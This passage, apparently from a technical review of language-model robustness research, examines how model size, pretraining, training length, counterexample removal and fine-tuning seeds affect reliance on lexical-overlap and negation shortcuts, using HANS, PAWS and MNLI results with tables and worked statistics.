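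Much larger models didn't close the gap either. Gupta and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 92.1% on ordinary Quora pairs but 50.8% on PAWS, where the best of their fine-tuned models reached 50.9%. Since PAWS also tests word overlap, the RoBERTa result on HANS may depend on something about MNLI or the HANS templates, and not only on model size.

To test reading comprehension, Bandel and colleagues had annotators rewrite questions to share more words with a passage, then asked models whether the passage contained the answer. After one epoch of training, ELECTRA's HEUR score was 58.1 for the small model, 37.1 for base and 18.1 for large. Training for six epochs changed these scores by less than two points, so larger size and longer training don't always have the same effect.

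### Separating size from pretraining and training length

A comparison between BERT-base after one epoch and RoBERTa-large after six changes the model's size, its pretraining and the length of fine-tuning all at once. Bandel and colleagues' HANS results make it possible to vary them one at a time:

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same | Non-entailed pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
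| BERT-base to BERT-large, six epochs | size | pretraining recipe, epochs | 43.5 to 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large, six epochs | size | pretraining recipe, epochs | 76.8 to 92.4 |
| BERT-base to RoBERTa-base, six epochs | pretraining | approximate size, epochs | 43.5 to 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, one to six epochs | length of fine-tuning | model | 9.7 to 76.8 |

Model size has a separate effect in both families, but at six epochs it is smaller than the effect of RoBERTa's longer pretraining. Bandel and colleagues suggest that the larger models' advantage also begins in pretraining, because these models were noticeably better at predicting unusual sentences before any fine-tuning.

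Part of the size effect is that the larger model improves in fewer epochs. RoBERTa-large had a lower HEUR score after one epoch (18.4) than RoBERTa-base had after six (21.2), and the gap between them shrank from 71 points after the first epoch to 17 after the sixth. RoBERTa-base might have caught up further with more training. Comparing the models after the same number of epochs is fair in that both have seen the same amount of data, but it doesn't show what score each would eventually reach.

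The fine-tuning method also affects HANS accuracy. Bhargava and colleagues tried adapters, small added layers that are trained while the pretrained weights stay fixed. With adapters, BERT-large scored almost as well on MNLI as it did after ordinary fine-tuning (84.8% compared with 85.9%), but much worse on HANS (57.2% compared with 72.0%). They ran this experiment once per model.

The best control for pretraining data comes from Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They used seven OPT decoders with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text, and fine-tuned each on just 16 examples. They averaged over ten different samples of examples and tested on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. The models up to 2.7 billion parameters did at most 3 points better than the smallest one:

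| OPT model | Gain over OPT-125M, trained on RTE (points) | Gain over OPT-125M, trained on MNLI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 10 |
| 13 billion | 14 | 11 |
| 30 billion | 9 | 7 |

Performance generally improved with size, but the largest model did worse than the two next-largest. In a second family, Pythia, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 9 points higher than the 410-million-parameter model after training on RTE. Mosbach and colleagues also found that more training examples helped the larger OPT models on HANS but not the smallest ones.

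The size at which models begin to rely less on word overlap therefore depends on their training. With 16 examples, OPT needed several billion parameters to improve, while RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, did very well when trained on all of MNLI.

### Whether the result carries over to negation and hypothesis-only cues

Bandel and colleagues limit their conclusion to lexical overlap and call for more research on other heuristics. Larger pretrained BERT models did better on the worst of the six negation groups in Pham and colleagues' study, which is some reason to expect a similar result for negation.

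Other tests covered the same four encoders. In the table below, the second column shows Bandel and colleagues' results after six epochs. The other two columns repeat earlier results from the random-premise test, where higher is better, and from pairs with an added negation, where a smaller gap is better.

| Encoder | Non-entailed HANS overlap pairs right (%) | Answers changed with a random premise (%) | Gap on added negation (points) |
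|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 43.5 | 74.6 | 20.0 |
| BERT-large | 68.0 | 64.3 | 18.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 76.8 | 73.4 | 19.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.4 | 69.8 | 20.2 |

The large models did much better on HANS, which tests word overlap, slightly worse on the random-premise test and about the same on negation. The studies trained their models separately, so small differences mean little, but a model can improve on word overlap without improving on the other two tests. The random-premise result is the most relevant to hypothesis-only cues.

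Larger models had similarly uneven results. Gupta and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter T5, trained on SNLI, scored 98.9% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS but 74.4% on a separate set of hand-written negation items, which may be harder. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* that GPT-4, prompted without examples, got every non-entailed overlap pair right. Its accuracy on MNLI items fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when they added irrelevant phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses. Adding repeated phrases without negation lowered it to 67.4%, so negation doesn't explain the whole drop.

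The cues also differ in how much of the training data they affect. McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 MNLI training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, about 0.6% of the total. A model can stop using the overlap heuristic on these pairs with almost no effect on its average training loss. Cues in the hypothesis help with far more of the data, so ignoring them would raise the loss more.

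A model might even replace one cue with another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a method that adds corrections for shortcuts one at a time. The first correction lowered HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 56.6%, and accuracy reached 62.3% only with six corrections. In MNLI, 261 of the full-overlap pairs contradict the overlap heuristic, and 133 of those have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn from these pairs to answer "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. This exception to the overlap heuristic would depend on a negation cue, and HANS wouldn't detect it because it has no such pairs.

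## Removing counterexamples from the training data

Larger encoders do better than smaller ones on HANS, but their scores don't show why. Pretraining might make them resistant to misleading cues in general, or they might learn more from the few training items that go against the cue. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested the second explanation in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* by removing those items from the training data.

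### The removal experiment

Tu and colleagues found 727 counterexamples to the overlap heuristic among the roughly 393,000 items in the MNLI training data, or 0.185%. In these items, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, probably because they matched words differently.

Tu and colleagues ranked all the contradiction and neutral items by

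overlap = hypothesis words that also occur in the premise / all hypothesis words

They then removed increasing numbers of items from the top of the list, fine-tuned models on the rest, and tested them on HANS. As a control, they removed the same number of items at random, because a smaller training set might lower accuracy by itself. They fine-tuned each model for 20 epochs, kept the version that did best on ordinary MNLI items, and averaged the results over five seeds (random numbers that fix the order of the training data and the initial weights of the classifier layer).

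Removing the high-overlap examples lowered HANS accuracy in every model, while removing examples at random did not change it. With 6.4% of the data removed, most of the pretrained models were close to chance (50%), no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell slightly later than the others'. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps models generalise from a small number of examples but doesn't teach them to handle patterns that are missing from the fine-tuning data.

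The 6.4% amounts to about 25,000 items, roughly 35 times the 727 with full overlap. Most of the removed hypotheses must therefore have contained at least one word that wasn't in the premise. The experiment shows that the models needed non-entailed items with high overlap, but not that the 727 alone were enough.

A second, more precise experiment tested paraphrase detection. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on Quora question pairs and several other datasets, and it scored 45.9% on PAWS. When they removed 228 Quora pairs that have identical words but aren't paraphrases, about 0.06% of the Quora data, accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. Removing the 727 MNLI items from the additional data made little difference (44.3%, against 45.0% for random removal), so the useful counterexamples were those for the task itself.

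### Why HANS improved and PAWS didn't

With all the training data in place, the models had these accuracies:

| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Quora (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

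Size and pretraining helped on HANS, but on PAWS no pretrained model beat the one without pretraining by more than two points. Tu and colleagues counted 247 counterexamples in the Quora data too, so having some counterexamples isn't enough for pretraining to help much.

Tu and colleagues suspected that models need more counterexamples to do well on PAWS than on HANS. To check, they trained models directly on 11,990 PAWS pairs and on the same number of HANS pairs. All the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but they improved slowly on PAWS and struggled to reach about 90% even with the full training set. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 for HANS, and have deeper grammatical structure. The accuracy of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base fell as sentences became longer and more complex. HANS is also built from templates, which makes its patterns easy to learn from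 a few examples.

Results within HANS fit this explanation less well. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are of the lexical-overlap type, and both BERT-base (75.8%) and RoBERTa-base (88.5%) did best on that part of HANS, as expected. But RoBERTa-base's lead over BERT-base was almost as large on the other two parts (about 11 points, compared with 13), even though only about a hundred counterexamples cover them. Pretraining must have contributed something that doesn't depend closely on the number of matching counterexamples.

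### Why rare items are learned late

Longer training was part of Tu and colleagues' explanation. BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary MNLI items levelled off after about three epochs, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until around the tenth. Non-entailed training items with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to reach a loss near zero. Training that ends when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore be too short for the model to learn these items.

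The arithmetic of the training loss suggests why. The loss on an item is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. If counterexamples are a fraction p of the data, their share of the total loss is

share = p × L₁ / [p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₂]

where L₁ is their average loss and L₂ is the average loss on everything else. The losses below are invented, and p is 0.185%:

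| Stage | Loss on counterexamples | Loss on other items | Counterexamples' share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.2% |
| Early | 3.00 | 0.40 | 1.4% |
| Late | 3.00 | 0.02 | 22% |

An untrained model gives each label a probability of about a third, so every item has the same loss. The model soon learns the heuristic, which lowers the loss on most items and raises it on the counterexamples. By the late stage, the model gives the correct label a probability of 98% on ordinary items and 5% on counterexamples, for losses of about 0.02 and 3 per item. The counterexamples contribute 0.00185 × 3 = 0.0056 to the average loss and the other items contribute 0.99815 × 0.02 = 0.0200, so 0.185% of the data accounts for about a fifth of the loss.

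The counterexamples' share of the loss only approximates their influence on the model. Each item pushes up the correct label's score in proportion to one minus that label's probability, which is 0.95 for the counterexamples and 0.02 for the rest. By that measure, the counterexamples have about 8% of the influence, more than 40 times their share of the data. But mislabelled items keep a high loss too, so late in training the model can also memorise labelling errors.

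Longer training doesn't always help. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) compared 3 epochs of training with 20. BERT-base's accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs rose only from 29.3% to 32.6%, and RoBERTa-base's stayed at 48.2%. Their models may already have made most of the possible gain in the first three epochs. Bandel and colleagues, who found that longer training had a large effect, started their comparison after one epoch.

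### Whether the ability comes from pretraining

If larger models learn more from the same counterexamples, the reason might be pretraining or their greater capacity during fine-tuning. Bandel and colleagues suspected pretraining and looked for evidence in models they hadn't fine-tuned. They took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data and ranked them by the average probability that three sizes of GPT-2 assigned them. They labeled the top fifth probable and the bottom fifth improbable.

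They then measured each encoder's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the words of a sentence better and is 1 for perfect prediction:

| Family | Sentences | Perplexity, base | Perplexity, large | Improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | probable | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| BERT | improbable | 11.2 | 9.5 | 15.1 |
| RoBERTa | probable | 2.4 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| RoBERTa | improbable | 14.1 | 9.4 | 33.3 |

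The larger models improved mainly on improbable sentences, and Bandel and colleagues speculate that the same skill helps with rare training items. The link is weak because an unusual Wikipedia sentence isn't a counterexample to word overlap, and predicting its words differs from learning a rule from it.

The contrast also depends on the measure used. Perplexities of 2.4 and 2.5 leave little room for improvement. Measured by average loss per word, which is the logarithm of perplexity, the gap narrows to about 4% versus 7% for BERT and 10% versus 15% for RoBERTa. The contrast disappears among the smallest models, where going from BERT-tiny to BERT-mini improved perplexity by nearly 60% on both kinds of sentence.

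Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran a more direct test by varying both the amount of pretraining data and the number of counterexamples. They pretrained RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned the models on artificial tasks that either of two rules could solve. In one task, the positive sentences all had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the negative sentences had neither. They then tested each model on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, to see which rule it had learned.

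In some versions, a small share of the training items supported only the grammatical rule. The models came to prefer that rule at these levels:

| Pretraining data | Share of counterexamples at which the preference changed |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | already partly changed at 0% |

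More pretraining reduced the number of counterexamples a model needed, which supports the main part of Tu and colleagues' explanation. But RoBERTa-base sometimes chose the grammatical rule with no counterexamples, so their claim that models can't go beyond the patterns in the fine-tuning data is too strong. Warstadt and colleagues also considered smaller models for the smaller datasets, so size may account for part of the trend. Real NLI also requires much more than recognizing a verb ending.

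Fine-tuning can even remove an ability that pretraining provided. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) had RoBERTa-large fill a gap between the two sentences with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Without any NLI training, it scored 62.6% on HANS. Training on 512 MNLI items per label raised its MNLI accuracy from 51.1% to 84.3% but lowered its HANS accuracy to 54.8%. At MNLI's usual rate, those 1,536 items would include only about three full-overlap counterexamples, so training on them is much like training on data with the counterexamples removed. When Utama and colleagues penalised large changes to the pretrained weights, HANS accuracy fell only to 60.2%.

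Rajaee and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT-base, which began with no strong preference for either answer on HANS. After training on 32 items per label, it got 98.3% of the entailed pairs right and 3.3% of the non-entailed pairs. Sampling evenly across levels of overlap, which adds many counterexamples, helped only somewhat. With 512 items per label, BERT-base got 15.8% of the non-entailed pairs right under even sampling and 0.1% under ordinary sampling, and results varied widely between runs.

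### An objection from a second round of training

Rajaee and colleagues also report that removing counterexamples has little effect, which seems to contradict Tu and colleagues. Their experiment used a method from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2021) that finds counterexamples without a list of cues. The method trains a simple model, which ignores word order, on MNLI and collects every item that the model never learns or learns and then forgets. These roughly 63,000 "forgettable" items include an unusually high share of counterexamples. A pretrained model trains first on all of MNLI and then on the forgettable items alone.

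The second round raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5% in Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' tests, while a second round on random items gave 63.6%. It also helped larger models such as XLNet-large, which improved from 76.1% to 83.1%.

Rajaee and colleagues repeated the method but left high-overlap, non-entailed items out of the second round:

| Model | Training | HANS, all pairs (%) | Entailed pairs (%) | Non-entailed pairs (%) |
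|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | first round only | 63.9 | 98.5 | 29.3 |
| BERT-base | second round, all forgettable items | 73.8 | 91.8 | 55.9 |
| BERT-base | second round without 6,350 high-overlap items | 72.3 | 93.5 | 51.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | first round only | 73.3 | 98.5 | 48.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | second round, all forgettable items | 78.9 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | second round without 6,350 high-overlap items | 78.4 | 95.9 | 60.8 |

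Overall HANS accuracy barely changed, but RoBERTa-base's accuracy rose by about 8 points on entailed pairs and fell by 9 on non-entailed pairs. That drop erased about two-fifths of its gain from the second round. BERT-base lost less than a fifth of its gain.

More importantly, both models had already trained on the removed items in the first round. The experiment shows that the models didn't need to see those items again, whereas Tu and colleagues' models never saw them. A finding by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggests how other items could have helped. After the first round, BERT-base could already separate entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs fairly well, but only with a very high probability threshold for answering entailment. After the second round, the usual threshold of 0.5 worked. Many kinds of difficult item could correct this overconfidence without teaching the model anything new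 about word order.

Another of Rajaee and colleagues' results supports the counterexample explanation. They tested MNLI-trained models on SNLI items at different levels of overlap. BERT-base got 13.3% of the non-entailed items right when overlap was complete, but 83.0% when it was between 80% and 100%. For RoBERTa-base, the figures were 17.6% and 92.7%. In training data, non-entailed items with nearly complete overlap are much more common than those with complete overlap, since changing "two men" to "two women" is enough to produce one. The models failed where counterexamples were rare, although wrong labels in the small full-overlap group may make the failure look worse than it is.

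Rajaee and colleagues also found a reverse bias. When overlap was above zero but below 20%, BERT-base got 96.7% of non-entailed items right but only 55.5% of entailed ones. RoBERTa-base got 68.6% of the entailed items right, still far below its score on the non-entailed ones. HANS can't detect this bias because all its pairs have full overlap, and the second round of training didn't fix it.

### Later tests on language models

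Researchers can't run a removal test on a prompted model unless they have its training data and can afford to retrain it. They have instead changed the data for post-training, the stage that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) investigated why the language model Tülu 3 tended to write "I hope it is correct" when answering two-part mathematics problems. When none of the post-training examples contained the phrase, the model never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. Changing the mix of examples with and without the phrase changed how often it appeared. The experiment measured what a model writes rather than how it labels sentence pairs, but the mix of examples again determined the behaviour.

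*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) used post-training data in which either 10% or 90% of examples had a misleading feature, for mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. Even at 90%, a tenth of the examples lack the feature, so the design can't show what happens when counterexamples are as rare as in MNLI.

### Whether the explanation extends to negation

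Entailments with a negation word make up 0.7% of the training data in the six-group version of MNLI, about four times the share of the 727 overlap counterexamples. Based on these shares alone, negation should be easier to overcome than word overlap, but BERT still did poorly on its worst group.

How hard the correct rule is to learn also matters. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied 20 combinations of a grammatical rule and a misleading cue. For each, they measured how easily a classifier could detect the rule and the cue from a pretrained model, and how many counterexamples the model needed before it followed the rule. The easier the rule was to detect relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. This is only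 a correlation, since they didn't change how detectable a rule was and then retrain the model.

In one of their tasks, the cue was a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't, because its negation is in the wrong place to allow "ever". Working out what "not" applies to is harder than spotting it. NLI also requires comparing the result with the premise, so 0.7% may be too few counterexamples for negation even if 0.185% helps a great deal with swapped nouns.

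The second round of training gives a little evidence on this. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues searched MNLI hypotheses for six words, including "not", "no" and "never". These words appeared in 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other items in MNLI, but in 9.9% of contradictions and 11.5% of other items in the forgettable set. Negation was therefore no longer associated with contradiction in that set, yet training on it didn't improve results on the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. Those tests include odd added phrases and other changes, so they are a poor measure of reliance on negation.

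Nobody seems to have published an experiment that retrains encoders of several sizes on MNLI without its negated entailments and, as a control, on MNLI with equally many random items removed. SNLI comes close to the first condition because its training data happens to have no counterexamples for "nobody is". If Tu and colleagues are right, even a large encoder trained on SNLI should tend to answer contradiction when "Nobody is in a pool" follows from the premise. It might do better, since Warstadt and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base usually preferred the grammatical rule to a cue based on the word "the", even without any counterexamples. But "nobody" affects a sentence's meaning much more than "the" does, and often does make a hypothesis false.

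### Why hypothesis-only cues are harder to remove

Hypothesis-only cues have no single list of counterexamples to remove. Lovering and colleagues describe the hypothesis-only cue as a combination of many unrelated word cues, such as "no" and "sleeping". *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020), which tried repeating the few training items that go against a bias, notes that several inseparable word biases can affect one item. For example, in the hypothesis "Nobody is outdoors", "nobody" suggests contradiction and "outdoors" suggests entailment. If the correct label is contradiction, the item is a counterexample to the "outdoors" cue but a typical case of the "nobody" cue.

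Removing a cue word from the items themselves is difficult because another word can take its place. When Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite NLI items to remove a misleading pattern, they told it not to do so by substituting near-synonyms.

Counterexamples can also be defined as the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The best such classifiers get about 60% of MNLI items right, so about 40% of the items go against the combined cues, over 200 times the share of the overlap counterexamples. Training therefore gives a full-input model plenty of evidence that the hypothesis alone isn't enough. This means the explanation that models learn from a tiny minority of examples doesn't apply here in its original form. A removal experiment would also have to discard about 40% of the data, and its control would have to discard the same amount.

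Further training on counterexamples helps a little. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base a second time on the forgettable items from a network trained only on hypotheses. BERT-base's accuracy on the MNLI test items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong rose from 76.5% to 78.0%, averaged over five seeds. The forgettable items from the model that ignored word order brought no improvement on that test, so the counterexamples had to match the cue being tested.

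## Repeated fine-tuning runs of the same model

Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on the same data with different random seeds produces different models. These models score nearly the same on the standard MNLI test, but their scores on HANS can differ by as much as those of two models of different sizes.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights, made three passes through the data, and differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the MNLI development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

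On HANS, the runs differed most on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. When the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. When the premise had a prepositional phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. A researcher with only one run could conclude that BERT ignores word order or that it usually doesn't, depending on the run.

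The runs also disagreed on some ordinary items. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 development items and all were wrong on 526. On the remaining 28%, some runs were right and others wrong. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of items.

### Why nearly equal test scores can hide different rules

Full-overlap counterexamples make up about 0.185% of the MNLI training data. If the development set has the same share, it contains about 18. Getting all 18 right instead of all 18 wrong would change a model's accuracy by less than 0.2 points, well within the 1.2-point range of the 100 runs. A model that uses word order and one that uses only word overlap could therefore have nearly the same MNLI score.

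McCoy, Min and Linzen explain the spread by local minima. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss and stops near a local minimum, where small changes no longer lower the loss. If many minima have about the same loss on the training data, the random start and the order of the items decide which one the model ends up near. Models near some minima may use word order, while others rely on word overlap. People, by contrast, learn much the same grammar from very different childhood conversations. McCoy, Min and Linzen therefore suggest that models need stronger inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some rules over others.

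The experiment is compatible with this explanation but doesn't test it, because it included no analysis of the valleys. Some runs might instead be further along in learning the same rule, because models learn rare items late and three passes through the training data may not be enough. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found that BERT's HANS accuracy fluctuated throughout training while its MNLI accuracy stayed steady. Part of the spread between finished runs may therefore depend on when training stopped.

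The same fluctuations make it hard to pick a good run. Researchers usually keep the version of a model that scores highest on an ordinary development set. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on MNLI and SNLI rose and fell together during training (correlation above 0.95), but neither was closely correlated with accuracy on diagnostic sets.

### Whether better pretraining narrows the spread

Diender (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base 30 times for a master's thesis, *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, and compared the results with those of the 100 BERT runs. The two models are about the same size, so this compares their pretraining. The table covers six of the 15 kinds of non-entailed pair in HANS. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical run is from the average.

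| Non-entailed HANS pairs | BERT mean (%) | BERT deviation (points) | RoBERTa mean (%) | RoBERTa deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 17 | 91 | 6 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 45 | 15 | 67 | 8 |
| Passive turned into active | 1 | 1 | 18 | 10 |
| Prepositional phrase after the subject | 12 | 7 | 50 | 7 |
| Clause after a word such as "unless" | 41 | 12 | 60 | 10 |
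| Clause after a verb such as "said" | 17 | 8 | 54 | 9 |

RoBERTa was much more accurate than BERT, but not always more consistent across runs. Of the 15 kinds of pair, its deviation was smaller than BERT's on six, larger on six and the same on three. Runs also can't differ much when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. That is why BERT was consistent on passives, where nearly every run failed, and partly why RoBERTa was consistent on swaps, where nearly every run succeeded. The pairs joined by "and" are a fairer comparison because neither model was close to either limit. On those pairs, the deviation was 15 points for BERT and 8 for RoBERTa.

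Diender found that two BERT runs shared about two-thirds of their mistakes on ordinary MNLI items, while two RoBERTa runs shared only about half. RoBERTa may vary more than BERT in which items it gets wrong. But Diender used different code from McCoy, Min and Linzen and trained on more than one type of graphics processor, and either difference could have added variation.

### Deviations in comparisons of size

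The repeated runs by Bhargava and colleagues also provide deviations by size:

| Encoder | HANS deviation, standard program (points) | HANS deviation, own program (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-medium | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| BERT-base | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| BERT-large | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| ALBERT-base | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The large model varied less than the base model in all three families with their own program, but only in RoBERTa with the standard one. BERT-medium varied little with either program because it scored close to chance every time. The spread seems widest in models that have begun to overcome the overlap heuristic but don't do so reliably. As models get larger, they could therefore become less consistent before they become more consistent.

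Most of these deviations are rough estimates from only three or four runs. With three runs, the true deviation could plausibly be half the estimate or several times the estimate.

### How many runs a comparison needs

With Bhargava and colleagues' own program, BERT-base averaged 69% on HANS over 16 runs, with a deviation of 4 points. BERT-large averaged 77.8% over three runs, with a deviation of 2.4. The standard error of the difference between two averages is

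standard error = √(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂)

where s is each model's deviation and n is its number of runs. Here it is √(16/16 + 5.76/3), or about 1.7 points. The gap of 8.8 points is about five times as large, so the choice of fine-tuning seeds is very unlikely to explain it. Because BERT-large had only three runs, the 95% confidence interval is still wide, from about 4 to 13 points.

If each model had only one run, the deviation of the difference would be √(16 + 5.76), or about 4.7 points. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, BERT-base would then come out ahead about 3% of the time. The risk is much greater when the true gap is small, or when the two scores come from different programs:

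| Comparison, one run each | Gap between averages (points) | Deviation of the difference (points) | Chance of the wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, own program | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1% |
| BERT-base and BERT-large, own program | 8.8 | 4.7 | 3% |
| BERT-base, own program, and BERT-large, standard program | 3.0 | 4.5 | 25% |
| ALBERT-base and ALBERT-large, own program | 1.3 | 2.7 | 32% |

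Comparing models on individual parts of HANS is even riskier. BERT-base's scores on subject-object swaps had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs, so the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 24 points (17 × √2). If a larger model had the same standard deviation and a true average 20 points higher, it would still score lower about a fifth of the time when each model was run once. Even an average over five runs would have a standard error of 7.6 points.

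Some of the size differences on HANS are larger than the variation between fine-tuning runs. In Bandel and colleagues' experiments, the median for RoBERTa-large on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs after one epoch was 72 points above the median for RoBERTa-base. The best and worst of the 100 BERT runs differed by about 50 points on those pairs.

### Software and training settings

Bhargava and colleagues' two averages for BERT-base differ by 15 points, which shows that more runs don't help if the programs differ. They trained for four epochs with their own program and suggest that a different batch size (the number of items the model processes before each update) may explain the wider spread between runs. They also cite question-answering research in which even the version of a mathematics library affected the results.

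Papers often reuse settings such as training length from earlier work. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) trained BERT-base for three epochs to match previous HANS studies, but notes that training for more than ten epochs significantly improved HANS accuracy in every condition it tested.

Methods that discourage models from using cues can make runs less consistent. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trained BERT-base together with a small, weak model that had already learned the cues, so that BERT-base had less to gain from learning them too. One version averaged 66% on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, but the deviation over six runs was 20 points, so a single good run would be poor evidence that such a method works.

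### The pretraining seed

The 100 BERT runs shared one set of pretrained weights, so they can't show how much the results depend on chance in pretraining. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version five times. Each pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

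Two models with the same pretrained weights but different fine-tuning seeds agreed on 88.3% of the non-entailed HANS pairs. When the pretraining seed differed as well, agreement fell to 81.9%. On ordinary MNLI items, agreement fell only from 93.6% to 90.1%. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

The standard error of 1.7 points in the BERT example leaves out chance variation between sets of pretrained weights, because all the BERT-base runs used one set and all the BERT-large runs used another. A 20-point range on half of HANS is about 10 points on the whole set, which for 25 models suggests a standard deviation of around 2.5 points. If that applied to both sizes, the standard error would rise to √(1 + 1.92 + 6.25 + 6.25), or about 3.9. The 8.8-point gap would still be more than two standard errors, but that is much weaker evidence for a size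 effect than the original five.

Sellam and colleagues recommend estimating such uncertainty by resampling. They draw pretraining seeds and test items at random, allowing repeats in both, and calculate the average accuracy. Repeating this many times shows how much the average might vary with other seeds and items. All 25 models are the size of BERT-base, so they don't allow a comparison of sizes.

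### Comparing sizes item by item

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tested whether larger models do worse on any particular items. They pretrained five sizes of BERT with ten seeds each and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, giving 50 models per size. A single BERT-large model did worse than a single BERT-base model on 4.5% of MNLI items and better on 7%. But two BERT-base models with different fine-tuning seeds gave different answers on about 8% of items, so most of those differences could be noise.

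Zhong and colleagues instead calculated how often each size got each item right across its runs. To measure the noise, they also made two mixed groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones. Any difference between the mixed groups must be due to chance. This gives a minimum for the share of items on which the larger model really is worse:

share of items worse ≥ share with a drop of at least t − share with such a drop between mixed groups

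BERT-large's accuracy was at least 40 percentage points lower than BERT-mini's on 4.22% of items, while the mixed groups showed a drop of that size on 0.35%. BERT-large was therefore worse than BERT-mini on at least 3.9% of items, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. It was worse than BERT-base on at least 1.2%.

A standard statistical test found no items on which BERT-large was worse than BERT-base, even with ten pretraining seeds per size. Zhong and colleagues' method could detect such items with two seeds per size, though its estimate was then only 0.4% of items.

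Wrong labels explain some of these items but not all. One of the researchers checked a sample of MNLI items that BERT-mini nearly always got right and BERT-large nearly always got wrong, and judged 66% of the labels correct, compared with 86% for other items. The researchers found no obvious pattern in the correctly labelled ones. They released the models' predictions, so others could check whether "never" or "nobody" is unusually common in these items.

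The average variance due to fine-tuning seeds rose with model size, from 0.036 in BERT-mini to 0.043 in BERT-large, while the variance due to pretraining seeds fell from 0.017 to 0.007, so the total hardly changed. The maximum variance for a single item is 0.25. These figures are for ordinary MNLI items, and the MultiBERTs results suggest that pretraining seeds matter more on HANS.

### Negation and hypothesis-only tests

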